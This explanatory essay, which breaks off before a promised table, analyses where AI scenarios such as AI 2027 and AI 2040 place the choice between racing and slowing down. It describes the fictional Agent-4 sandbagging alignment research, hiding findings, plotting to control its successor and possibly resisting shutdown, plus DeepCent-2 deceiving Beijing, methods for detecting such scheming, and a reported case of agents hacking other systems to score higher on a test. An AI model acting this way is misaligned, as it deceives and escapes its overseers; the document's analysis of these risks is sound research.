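# Where AI scenarios place the choice between racing and slowing down

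## What a branch point is and why its place matters

A scenario is a description of a possible future, usually a story that runs from the present to some later date. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) traces the practice to Herman Kahn, who wrote about nuclear war at the American research institute RAND, and to Pierre Wack, who built scenarios for the oil company Shell in the 1970s. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) collects 77 definitions from the planning literature and concludes that scenarios exist in sets, whose members should differ in some way that matters. A scenario set is two or more futures that an author publishes together so that readers can compare them. The branch point is the moment or condition at which those futures separate.

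Many scenario sets about advanced AI split into a future where developers race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, and one where they slow down. The branch point is one committee's vote in AI 2027 and one president's choice among several plans in AI 2040. Other scenarios place it at an accident, or describe change so gradual that no branch point is visible. Its place matters because it suggests to readers where they could change the outcome. A scenario decided by a vote suggests persuading the voters, but that comes late if the vote only confirms what years of preparation made possible. A single dramatic choice may therefore misrepresent how a slowdown could happen, to a degree that depends partly on what kind of scenario the author set out to write.

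### Forecasts, exploratory scenarios and recommendations

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by the question the user wants to answer. A forecast answers "what will happen?", an exploratory scenario "what can happen?", and a recommendation "how can we reach a given target?"

Forecasters put a branch point where they can no longer tell which way events will go. They think everything before it follows from trends and incentives, but that at the branch something small could change the outcome. Where they place the branch is therefore a claim about causes, which critics can dispute.

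Writers of exploratory scenarios have more freedom in placing a branch point. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote *Advanced AI Possible Futures* to help policymakers think through distinct possibilities, and chose not to say how likely each one was. Where several of its stories began alike, CFG used the same opening text until "a distinctive event" separated them. This kind of branch point needs to produce worlds worth comparing, whether or not it would really decide the course of history.

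A scenario written as a recommendation has to give somebody something to do. Writers often work backwards, as in the "backcasting" that Bishop and colleagues describe, where planners fix a future state and then ask what would have to happen to reach it. Anyone who works back from a good outcome will look for a person or body able to bring it about, so the branch point tends to be a decision by a president or a board. Its place is good evidence of what the writer wants done, but much weaker evidence of when the chance to do it will come. A recommendation can also contain a forecast. The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, describes its *AI 2040* as "a recommendation, not a prediction", but adds that it finds the scenario plausible enough to aim for, which is a modest forecast.

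Bishop and colleagues explain that the branches of a probability tree are things that could happen, while those of a decision tree are things that people decide. The two kinds of tree look identical, so a fork between "race" and "slowdown" is also ambiguous: it could be a chance event or a decision. Readers who mistake a chance event for a decision will overestimate how much control anyone had.

### Terms

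The examples in the table are invented. "Frontier" development means work on the most capable AI systems.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Developers or states advance AI as fast as they can because they fear a rival will get there first | A company skips a month of safety tests on hearing that a competitor will launch in spring |
| Slowdown | Someone deliberately reduces the pace of frontier AI development | A government caps the computing power that companies may spend on building stronger models |
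| Pause | A temporary stop | A company trains nothing new until it has repaired its security, then resumes |
| Halt | An open-ended stop | A treaty forbids large training runs until its members agree otherwise |
| Stall | Slower progress that nobody chose, because of technical limits or lack of money | An expensive training run brings little improvement and investors refuse to pay for the next |
| Branch point | The moment or condition at which a set's futures separate | A board approves a training run in one future and refuses it in the other |
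| Warning event | An incident or disclosure that makes a danger visible and could prompt a slowdown | An AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers |
| Drift | A change of course made up of many small steps, none of which decides the outcome | Over ten years, offices hand one routine decision after another to AI systems |
| Precondition | Something that must already be in place for a decision to slow down to be possible or to have effect | Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre before a treaty limits their use |

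People in the debate use these words inconsistently, which obscures some disagreements over whether to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and that progress would still seem fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected "stopping or pausing AI development" as infeasible and undesirable. Yet StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the same essay on Anthropic's decision to delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which is a pause, though only of one training run at one company. Critics think the distinction between slowing and stopping matters a great deal. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*,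 compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour does not help much if the driver needs to stop.

### Why the timing of a choice matters

AI systems already do part of the research that produces their successors. If they come to do most of it, progress could become very fast, in what forecasters call an intelligence explosion. CFG counts AI research as automated once AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold, at which rate three months bring as much progress as nine did before. Anthropic was already developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The figure comes from the independent evaluator METR, whose *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October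 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that extra time is more valuable late in an intelligence explosion than early, because haste is more dangerous then and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. But a developer can wait alone only as long as its lead lasts, meaning the months it is ahead of its nearest rival. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Waiting is therefore most useful late in the explosion, when each month of waiting also gives up the most progress.

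The strongest reason for writing a scenario around one decision is that a single meeting could settle a lot if the useful window is a few months long and a handful of people control the leading system. But such a short window is also a reason to doubt that the meeting would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Negotiating one would take more than a single meeting.

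### One decision, a warning event, or drift

When a scenario places the branch point at one decision, identifiable people choose at an identifiable time. Readers can see who is responsible and ask what would have changed their minds. But slowing down may then look finished once somebody has decided to do it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit for AI standards, complained to Fortune (2026) about "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He wanted predictable pacing across all the leading developers, with verification (ways for one party to check that another is keeping its word).

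Placing the branch point at a warning event puts more emphasis on the incident and less on people's decisions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems while trying to score higher on a security test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But people at OpenAI still had to decide to pause, and they could have reacted differently.

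A mathematical model of the race, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), gives a reason to expect little from warning events alone. A stripped-down version shows the idea. Suppose a developer thinks it would avoid disaster with probability $p$ if it got to advanced AI first, and that its rival would do so with probability $q$. A disaster costs everyone $D$, whoever causes it. The developer's expected loss is $(1-p)D$ if it goes first and $(1-q)D$ if the rival does, so going first saves it

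$$(1-q)D-(1-p)D=(p-q)D.$$

If $p=q$, this is zero however large $D$ is. A frightening accident then raises everyone's estimate of $D$ without changing the incentive to hurry. If the developer trusts itself more than its rival ($p>q$), the accident makes hurrying *more* attractive. On this account, a warning event slows the race only if it is severe enough to change the payoffs, for instance by leading governments to make developers liable for the harm they cause.

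The simplified version of the model leaves out the option of both sides stopping together, which people hope a warning event would make possible. OpenAI did pause, but one company's temporary pause is consistent with the model because it doesn't change the other companies' reasons to hurry.

Drift has no single moment of decision. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, uses "loss of control" for AI models that depart so far from their authorised limits that a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the results. IST's *Q&A* (2026) borrows Hemingway's line about going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly", and treats an overnight catastrophe as unlikely. Drift can also lead towards caution, if insurers, auditors and customers each add a small demand until fast development becomes awkward and expensive. Political scientists have a similar long-running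 dispute over whether institutions change in sudden breaks or by accumulation. Drift is a practical problem because nobody feels responsible for it, and a scenario without a decision gives readers little idea of when to act.

### Four questions to put to every case

Readers can compare scenarios and real slowdowns by asking the same four questions about each: who decides, what prompts the decision, what must already be in place, and whether anyone can reverse the choice or make it again.

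Who decides matters partly because it affects how far the decision reaches. A company can delay only its own training run, a government can bind every company on its territory, and a treaty can bind several governments. A warning event may prompt the decision, but an election or a calendar date may equally do so. Scheduled prompts have the advantage that nobody has to be harmed first.

Preconditions are easy to overlook because they tend to come before the exciting part of the story. Anthropic named two for a global slowdown, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*: the leading developers would have to take part, and they would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) also puts preconditions first. Companies would disclose how they use their computing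 power, with an independent auditor checking the figures, and would then shift some of it away from making models more capable. Few preconditions may be strictly necessary, however. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose a slowdown on American companies today with almost no preparation, for example by requiring them to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers. Preparation would make the measure cheaper and more effective, so a scenario that omits it leaves out something important, but the slowdown it describes may still be possible.

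Slowing down and racing are not equally reversible. A company that slows down can speed up again next month, although it may never regain its lead, while a company that races and loses control of its systems may get no further choice. Lifland wants to keep the option of speeding up again. He would pause AI research, try hard to negotiate with China, and resume only if the talks fail, as slowly as possible. Some measures require a new decision with every model. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that 60-day waits would delay superintelligence by about four months in total. The effect is small because research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

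Knowing when to reverse a slowdown is hard too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers whether governments could relax a treaty after a period without AI accidents. A lack of accidents is weak evidence that relaxing the treaty is safe, since it may only show that the restrictions work. Anyone who wanted to keep the treaty could also provoke an accident.

### The same events told twice

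Alder and Birch are two imaginary companies, and Birch is two months behind. In January Alder's insurer insists that outside auditors see the company's internal test results. In March the auditors find that Alder's newest model has been hiding mistakes in its own work. In April the head of engineering moves a fifth of the company's chips from training to repairing the model. In May Birch promises to wait if Alder waits, and lets the same auditors check that it does. In June Alder's board votes 4–3 to postpone its next training run by three months, and in September it votes to extend the delay.

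A writer who wants one branch point will choose June, when seven directors meet, one of them hesitates, and the outcome depends on that director's vote. This version is accurate, since Alder would have trained the model if that director had voted the other way.

Another writer could begin the story in January and treat the vote as one step among six. The board would have had no findings to discuss without the insurer's demand, and two directors would have voted no without Birch's promise. An engineer who thought he was solving a staffing problem had already ordered a slowdown in training in April. The delay would have lapsed in September if the board had not met again.

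| Question | Told as one decision | Told as a series of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Seven directors | An insurer, an engineer, a rival company and the directors, twice |
| What prompts the decision? | The auditors' findings | The findings, a shortage of staff, Birch's promise and an expiry date |
| What must already be in place? | The story takes it for granted | Access for auditors, and a rival willing to let them in |
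| Can anyone choose again or reverse it? | The story ends with the vote | Yes, in September |

The two versions also give different impressions of the odds. Suppose that in January the insurer has a 50% chance of getting its way, that Birch then has a 40% chance of making its promise, and that the board, if it has both, has a 60% chance of voting to wait. Assume too that the auditors are sure to find the fault and that nothing else could lead to a postponement. A reader who joins the story in June sees a 60% chance of a slowdown. In January the chance was $0.5\times0.4\times0.6$, or 12%. Raising the insurer's odds to 100% would have doubled that to 24%, while guaranteeing the hesitant director's vote would have raised it only to 20%.

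## AI 2027: a committee votes 6–4

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI race month by month, from mid-2025 until a committee vote in October 2027, where the story splits into two endings. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material to make it livelier. US Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), an article about the team's later proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040.

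AI 2027 is a forecast written as a story about a race between OpenBrain, an invented American company, and DeepCent, an invented Chinese one. Its authors were much more confident in the part up to the end of 2026 than in the rest, and thought the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to match people at most mental work, but that it would probably happen later.

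### How the committee comes to meet

By January 2027 in the story, AI agents have tripled the speed at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms. The multiplier reaches 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September, when a week brings about as much algorithmic progress as a year of work by people alone. The start of this curve no longer looks far-fetched. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about twice the earlier pace, close to the doubling OpenBrain achieves shortly before January 2027. However, METR was measuring how fast the models improve at tasks, not only how fast the algorithms improve. The committee votes during the steep part of the curve, which is still speculation.

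Agent-4 is a model that OpenBrain uses only internally. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, which OpenBrain has written down in a document called the Spec. But Agent-4's training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and OpenBrain can check honesty only in narrow areas where the right answer is easy to verify. Agent-4 ends up wanting to succeed and to speed up AI research, and it treats the Spec as a constraint, much as an ambitious chief executive treats regulation. It plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the Spec, so it has a motive to do bad work on any alignment research that could expose the plan.

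Agent-3, the older model that supervises Agent-4, finds the first clue. When it adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some alignment tasks. Noise normally makes a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been putting some of its ability into failing on purpose. The second clue comes from probes, tools that look for telltale patterns in a model's internal activity. They indicate that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes while working on something unrelated. Neither clue is proof, because AI models often behave oddly for no sinister reason and the probes are known to raise false alarms. OpenBrain's alignment researchers put the clues together in an internal memo.

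The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and use it to design a system that people can understand, even if that system is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but they hesitate because the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress sends subpoenas to officials, executives and researchers. A fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and European leaders, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China, hold summits to demand a pause. The White House is alarmed by the memo and by how powerful OpenBrain has become. The administration considers replacing the company's chief executive, backs off when employees protest, and settles for an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. This is quick to set up because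 the two sides only have to amend an existing defence contract.

The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project now depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it creates a serious risk of an AI takeover. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government sabotages the Chinese project or negotiates a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets some extra safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

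By this time several earlier decisions have narrowed what the committee can do:

- In February, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenBrain had strengthened its security, but not enough to keep out a determined state. The theft helps DeepCent to stay close.
- In March, OpenBrain lets its models reason in a dense internal code instead of English. This makes them more capable, and means that researchers can no longer simply read what a model is thinking.
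- In August, China approaches American diplomats about arms control and gets nowhere.
- By September, OpenBrain has put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity, because Agent-4 is the best hacker available.

Nobody in the story sees any of these decisions as a choice between racing and slowing down. Yet a different decision in February might have given the committee a longer lead to draw on, and a different one in March would have given it better evidence. AI 2027 splits the story in October, but a reader who wanted to make a slowdown more likely could reasonably start with any of the four.

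### The same count in both endings

In *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 inside the company in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. If the same ten people sit on the committee in both endings, at least two of them vote differently, since one switched vote would produce a 5–5 tie.

The measures the committee first approves in the two endings differ less than the matching vote counts suggest. The race ending follows the chief executive's compromise fairly closely. OpenBrain edits the Spec and retrains Agent-4 a little with a new technique, and the warning signs go away, but the problem remains. A real board would probably be tempted by the same compromise, since it lets everyone feel they have responded to the memo. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain restricts Agent-4 and looks for better evidence rather than shutting it down immediately.

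The leaked memo is a warning event, and without it there would be no committee. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to public anger and the members' own fears, but these, like the memo, come before both endings. In the scenario, then, a frightening disclosure can force a decision without determining which way it goes.

The best argument for putting the branch point at the vote is that its two possible results have very unequal consequences. After the vote to continue, the worried researchers can only look for more evidence, while Agent-4 improves much faster than they do. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve its own ends. OpenBrain has superintelligence by December 2027, and the government deploys it throughout the military and the administration. Once there are enough robots to do without people, the superintelligence kills everyone with a bioweapon. Every later opportunity to affect the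 outcome in the slowdown ending exists only because six people voted to slow down, and the race ending has no equivalent. The vote may well be the last moment at which people could still have affected the outcome, even if it was mostly decided elsewhere.

### What the slowdown ending needs after the vote

The vote gives OpenBrain time to do several difficult things, and the table lists the main ones. The last column combines risks that AI 2027 raises with others that follow from its set-up.

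| When | What has to go right | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so that they have to write to one another in English | Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity and could notice the preparations |
| October 2027 | Several dozen outside researchers join and catch copies of Agent-4 contradicting one another | The copies could have agreed on a better story beforehand |
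| October 2027 | OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and returns to older models | Agent-4 could resist, or already have copies elsewhere |
| November 2027 | The President closes the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain | The companies could refuse and fight the order in court |
| December 2027 | Talks with China on a mutual slowdown fail, but China does not attack | China is considering war if it cannot get a slowdown |
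| January 2028 | A new training method gives a model called Safer-2 the intended goals | The method could merely teach the model to look as if it had them |
| July 2028 | American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a treaty, and both governments accept it | The American system could be as disloyal as the Chinese one |

Outside researchers take frozen versions of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them, and ask each one the same questions about its past research. The versions cannot communicate, but they all give the same simple excuse, that the work is too complicated for people to understand. The researchers keep asking about details until the answers conflict. They also use a lie detector, which they trained on lies that the alignment team found in Agent-4's messages once it had to write in English. They discover that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to interpret the inner workings of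 AI models and was hiding this in order to control its successor. This finally gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The committee had voted to slow down on suspicion, and it would never have obtained this proof without the slowdown.

OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which is still misaligned but reasons in readable English, so researchers can see it plotting. It speeds up AI research by a factor of about 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, so by December the American lead has gone. OpenBrain makes up for this with computing power, because the President's takeover of its competitors raises its share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%. *AI 2027* acknowledges in a footnote that this would be a huge political and legal nightmare if the other chief executives resisted, and suggests that the government might win them over by bringing them into the project. In the story, they agree.

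In December, US and Chinese diplomats consider a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. Engineers think they could verify a deal, for instance by fitting both countries' AI chips with tamper-proof devices that report how the chips are used. But the two sides agree on nothing, because neither government wants to be seen giving in or believes the devices would stop the other from cheating. In February 2028, the President's AI adviser presents him with a compromise with China, but he chooses to race for victory instead.

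The Americans are racing again four months after voting to slow down. The slowdown delays superintelligence by about four months, from December 2027 in the race ending to April 2028. Some OpenBrain researchers beg for more time in April but do not get it. The slowdown is small and brief, but it matters a great deal in the story because researchers use the time to replace an AI system that is plotting against them with one that is not.

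The July treaty between the United States and China is mostly the work of their AIs. DeepCent-2, China's leading model, secretly approaches its American counterpart, Safer-4, and admits that it does not care about China. The two systems divide up the resources of space and design a public treaty that obliges both countries to replace their chips with ones that will run only an AI built to enforce the terms. Safer-4 reports this truthfully to the White House, while DeepCent-2 deceives Beijing. Peace therefore depends on China's AI betraying its government while America's stays loyal. Even then, a small committee controls the world's most powerful technology and has to decide not to use it to take over the country. AI 2027 says that decision could go either way.

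As a rough calculation, suppose that each of the seven steps in the table has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all seven succeed is then $0.8^7$, or about 21%. With 90% for each step, it would be $0.9^7$, or about 48%. The percentages are invented, and multiplying them understates the slowdown's chances wherever another route could replace a failed step. But winning the vote is valuable under both assumptions, because the chance of survival in the race ending is close to zero. Its value depends heavily on preparation, since raising every later step from 80% to 90% would more than double it.

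### How the authors wrote the two endings

AI 2027 did not originally have a fork. It was written one period at a time, by asking what would happen next, until it reached an ending. That draft was then scrapped and the process repeated. The process had no target ending, and it led to the race ending. The slowdown ending was written afterward to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, and it took several attempts.

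The race ending of AI 2027 is a forecast of what seemed most plausible to its authors. The slowdown ending is closer to backcasting, because it starts from the same situation in October 2027 and follows the course of events they thought most likely to leave people in control. They already thought the race ending more plausible, so the fork does not mark a point where they could no longer tell which way events would go. AI 2027 does not give the two endings even odds, although the committee votes 6–4 in each, in opposite directions.

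The order of writing probably also explains the date of the fork. Once the race ending was finished, the least disruptive way to add a hopeful one was to keep as much of the existing text as possible and branch at a late point where a change could still matter. Branching at the theft in February would have given OpenBrain a longer lead and made the hopeful ending depend less on luck. But the two endings would have shared much less of the story, making it harder for readers to see what the vote itself changed.

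*AI 2027* recommends neither ending. It treats slowing down as the better of the committee's two choices, but it disowns many of the decisions that follow, and it warned in 2025 that the team's actual proposals would look quite different. People who object to the slowdown ending's politics, such as the forced merger of America's AI companies, may therefore not be disagreeing with the team. They can still fairly object that the ending could not happen.

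### Lucky breaks and an AI that resists

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, objected in a review that the scenario's slowdown ending depends on lucky breaks. AI 2027 concedes much of this, calling its technical assumptions in that ending optimistic and including luck among the things that get humanity through.

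A partial defence of the slowdown ending is that almost any good outcome looks lucky when told in detail. The race ending's exact sequence of events is also very unlikely, but a similar objection to it would be weaker than Harms's, because many other sequences would have led to a similar disaster. Agent-4 would still have won if DeepCent had been three months behind instead of two, or if the robots had taken a year longer to build. The slowdown ending depends much more on particular steps going right. If Safer-2's training had failed without anyone noticing, the remaining steps would have gone ahead and ended in the same disaster.

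The largest piece of luck in both endings comes before the fork, when OpenBrain catches Agent-4 scheming. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that Agent-4 could very plausibly have escaped detection, because it is already somewhat superhuman at AI research and it is unclear how hard a real company would look. There would then have been no memo to leak and no committee vote, and the story would have continued into something like the race ending. The fork is therefore not meant as reassurance that people will get to choose.

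Readers have also asked why Agent-4 allows OpenBrain to lock its shared memory. One of the authors, replying online, called this a good objection and suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but mediocre at office politics, or that the committee might have made the decision where Agent-4 could not observe it and acted before it could react. Readers who find neither answer convincing, he added, can treat the objection as a reason to think the slowdown ending less likely, since the race ending already describes an AI that manipulates people into keeping it running. The second answer is the weakest, because locking the memory would take planning, programming and testing, which would be hard to hide from the system that guards the company's network.

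Veld (2026), *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, is a scenario about an AI that resists being shut down. Veld wrote it on a fellowship for AI safety researchers, with help from Kokotajlo, Lifland and their team, who published it on their blog. It changes two assumptions in *AI 2027*. In the original slowdown ending, OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, but Veld does not assume that the AI will accept this. He also gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are only one month behind at the start of 2027, whereas the other companies in *AI 2027* trail by three to nine months.

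The second change looks like a correction. Veld observes that several companies were competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026, and Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A one-month lead would make the original slowdown ending considerably harder to reach. In that ending, OpenBrain spends October training a weaker model and has lost its advantage over DeepCent by December. With American rivals a month behind, it would lose first place in about half that time. The President would also find it harder to argue that the rivals should hand over their computers to the company that had just admitted losing control of its AI.

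Resistance raises a more basic problem, because a vote to slow down could come too late to be carried out. The vote would have no effect if Agent-4 had already hidden copies of itself or gained influence over the people who would have to switch it off. The committee would have to act while OpenBrain could still enforce an order against its own model. Probably nobody would notice when OpenBrain lost that ability, since nobody had a reason to test such an order before the memo. The emergency shutdown system that officials agree on in August, which gets a single sentence in the story, may therefore matter more than the vote in October.

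It is far from certain that a real system in Agent-4's position would resist. AI 2027 argues that Agent-4 probably wouldn't try to escape, since somebody would eventually notice and it has more to gain by looking trustworthy. It also describes individual copies of Agent-4 as indifferent to being switched off, which happens to them all the time in ordinary research, and says that only the collective tries to preserve itself. But this reasoning fits the months before the memo better than the weeks after it, because Agent-4 has little to gain by looking trustworthy once OpenBrain suspects it and has cut its communications.

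### What happens when people play it out

People can also test a fork by acting it out. In a tabletop exercise, players make decisions as governments, companies or AI systems, and an organiser works out the consequences. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 such exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It says the exercises forced its writers to be concrete, since somebody playing a superhuman AI has to name the specific actions it takes, not just claim that it would find some way to win.

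The exercises are weakest on the point Veld disputes. When critics suggested more aggressive strategies for Agent-4, the author who replied said that none of these had come up in the games, and conceded that the players might have lacked imagination. People playing a system much cleverer than they are can only make the moves they can think of. The authors compare the problem to predicting a far stronger chess player. If the player in charge of Agent-4 accepts shutdown, we may learn more about the player than about the AI. The same problem affects the human roles, though less severely. After one game, a participant thought China had played too timidly and wanted to try again with a China that pressed for a deal from the start.

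Twenty-five games are also too few to estimate the odds of either outcome of the vote. If ten of them had ended in a slowdown, the underlying rate could still be anywhere from about 23% to 59% because of sampling error. That rate would also apply only to people who choose to spend a day on such games.

A longer record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began to develop in 2017. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects the impressions of the game's three senior facilitators after 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. In the version it describes, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree", a chart the designers drew up in advance to show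 which discoveries lead to which, and chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of. All the teams commit to their moves before learning what the others have done, and the facilitator then resolves everything at once. The facilitator also tracks each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber strength.

International agreements emerged repeatedly in these games, even though the set-up is a race, and so did problems with making them hold. The rules help to explain both. Players can talk to one another, which makes it easy to strike a deal. But a team that has promised to slow down still allocates its research in secret, and the others learn what it did only after committing their own moves. Monitoring a treaty may also use one of a team's two policy actions, leaving only one for everything else. These are crude versions of real obstacles. In AI 2027's December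 talks, too, the governments can agree on how a treaty would work and still not trust each other to keep it.

Cybersecurity matters more than newcomers might expect, because a team whose rival can steal its work has no secure lead and so has little time for caution. AI 2027 reflects this reasoning by making the theft of Agent-2 one of the turning points of early 2027.

Unexpected crises could change the course of a game dramatically, which gives some support to scenarios that hinge on a warning event. Crises did not necessarily make the players more careful, though. The study lists both crises and the destabilising effect of races as recurring themes, and a team that sees its rival in trouble may use the moment to overtake it.

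The 43 games seem to count against a single fork, but this is partly an effect of their format. Teams decide afresh in every turn, so a game will always produce a series of decisions, just as a story with two endings will always produce a single decision. Any agreement also has to hold through all the turns that follow. The stronger evidence is that agreements ran into trouble after the players had made them. The rules don't require this, since a team that wants to keep its word can do so in every turn.

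*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise with the opposite format. Participants play the senior committee of the US National Security Council on the day after an AI crisis called the Robot Insurgency. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, staff present the possible courses of action, and the participants recommend one to the President. Their situation is close to that of the Oversight Committee in October 2027. The exercise is a good way to find out what officials would want to know and which options they would find missing. But the organisers supply the crisis, the meeting and the list of options, so it cannot show whether any of them would exist in time.

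Intelligence Rising also has limits. Its results are what three facilitators remember and consider important, rather than a count of outcomes. Gruetzemacher, Avin and a third author, James Fox, helped design the game they were assessing. One of its purposes is to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, which gives the designers a reason to include dramatic crises. The technology tree reflects the designers' beliefs about how AI will develop. Most of the games took place before AI systems could do much research themselves, so players had less experience to draw on than they would now.

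A game also can't reproduce what real committee members would give up by voting for a slowdown. The company leaders and officials on the Oversight Committee stand to lose a great deal of power if OpenBrain slows down, and some of them have spent their careers reaching those positions. A player who casts the same vote can at most lose the game.

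## AI 2040: a president chooses among five plans in 2029

In *AI 2027*, ten unelected committee members decide whether to slow down. In the same team's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, a US president who has just won an election fought over AI chooses among five options instead of two. AI Futures Project published the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation. It starts from a world heading for superintelligence in about 2030 and describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay it until 2040.

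Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the group, told Lawfare that they wrote their policy proposal as a story to work out what carrying it out would involve, a test that many ambitious plans for AI fail. But Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government makes only good decisions in the story, while every other country has to behave believably. The story can therefore test what follows from the president's choice, but it isn't evidence that a president would make that choice.

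### An election with a deadline

In the scenario, as summarised in Hamamoto's (2026) *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide to the scenario and its supplements, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, which changes little. By 2028 the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget, and AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. The scenario leaves the winner open because the winner will carry out whichever plan they argued for in the debates. Voters therefore make much of the choice in November 2028, before the futures separate in 2029.

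The five plans come from a flow chart that Kokotajlo discussed with Lawfare. Its first question is whether America should race through an intelligence explosion faster than China can. Candidates who say yes, or who see no alternative, then decide whether to slow down a little for safety and whether to hold China back by force. Candidates who say no choose between two kinds of deal with China. Kokotajlo admits that the chart leaves out some options, such as America slowing down alone and hoping that China does the same.

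The scenario assumes that AI could fully automate AI research in 2030, which gives a president who takes office in January 2029 about a year to act. But Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, that his own median estimate is the end of 2028. If he is right, there is roughly an even chance that AI will be doing all the research before the new president is sworn in. In that case, the choice would have fallen to the previous president or to the companies.

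### The five plans and their odds

Plan D is what happens if the president changes nothing. The administration promises light regulation, the companies race one another through the intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in early 2031, about a year after AI can do all the coding. For what happens next, *AI 2040* refers readers to the race ending of *AI 2027*.

Under Plan C, the president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to chief executives and to China. The talks fail because China insists on checking compliance itself and the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. The leading American company reluctantly pauses, its competitors catch up, and the companies tell the president that they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety and still move comfortably faster than China. From there, the story follows the slowdown ending of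 *AI 2027*. The committee in *AI 2027* was, in effect, choosing between Plans C and D. The team now calls Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan", because a few months is too little time for small, hurried safety teams.

Under Plan B, the United States uses sabotage to lengthen its lead and spends the extra time on safety. The president merges the major American labs into one project under presidential control, and cyberattacks on China escalate to physical sabotage. By 2031 the choice is between handing control to AI systems and moving closer to war. Plan S is a worldwide halt that China agrees to. Existing models stay in use, research into better algorithms becomes illegal, and progress falls to a tenth of its former speed or less. Plan A also depends on a deal with China, but development continues slowly and in public view.

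Eli Lifland compared the plans in a supplement, "Comparing Possible Plans". The table gives his figures as Hamamoto read them on 4 October 2026. For these figures, Lifland assumed that the government attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of odds that five of the authors gave for each plan happening. Plan C+ is a version of Plan C in which the government regulates American companies instead of leaving the slowdown to the leading company.

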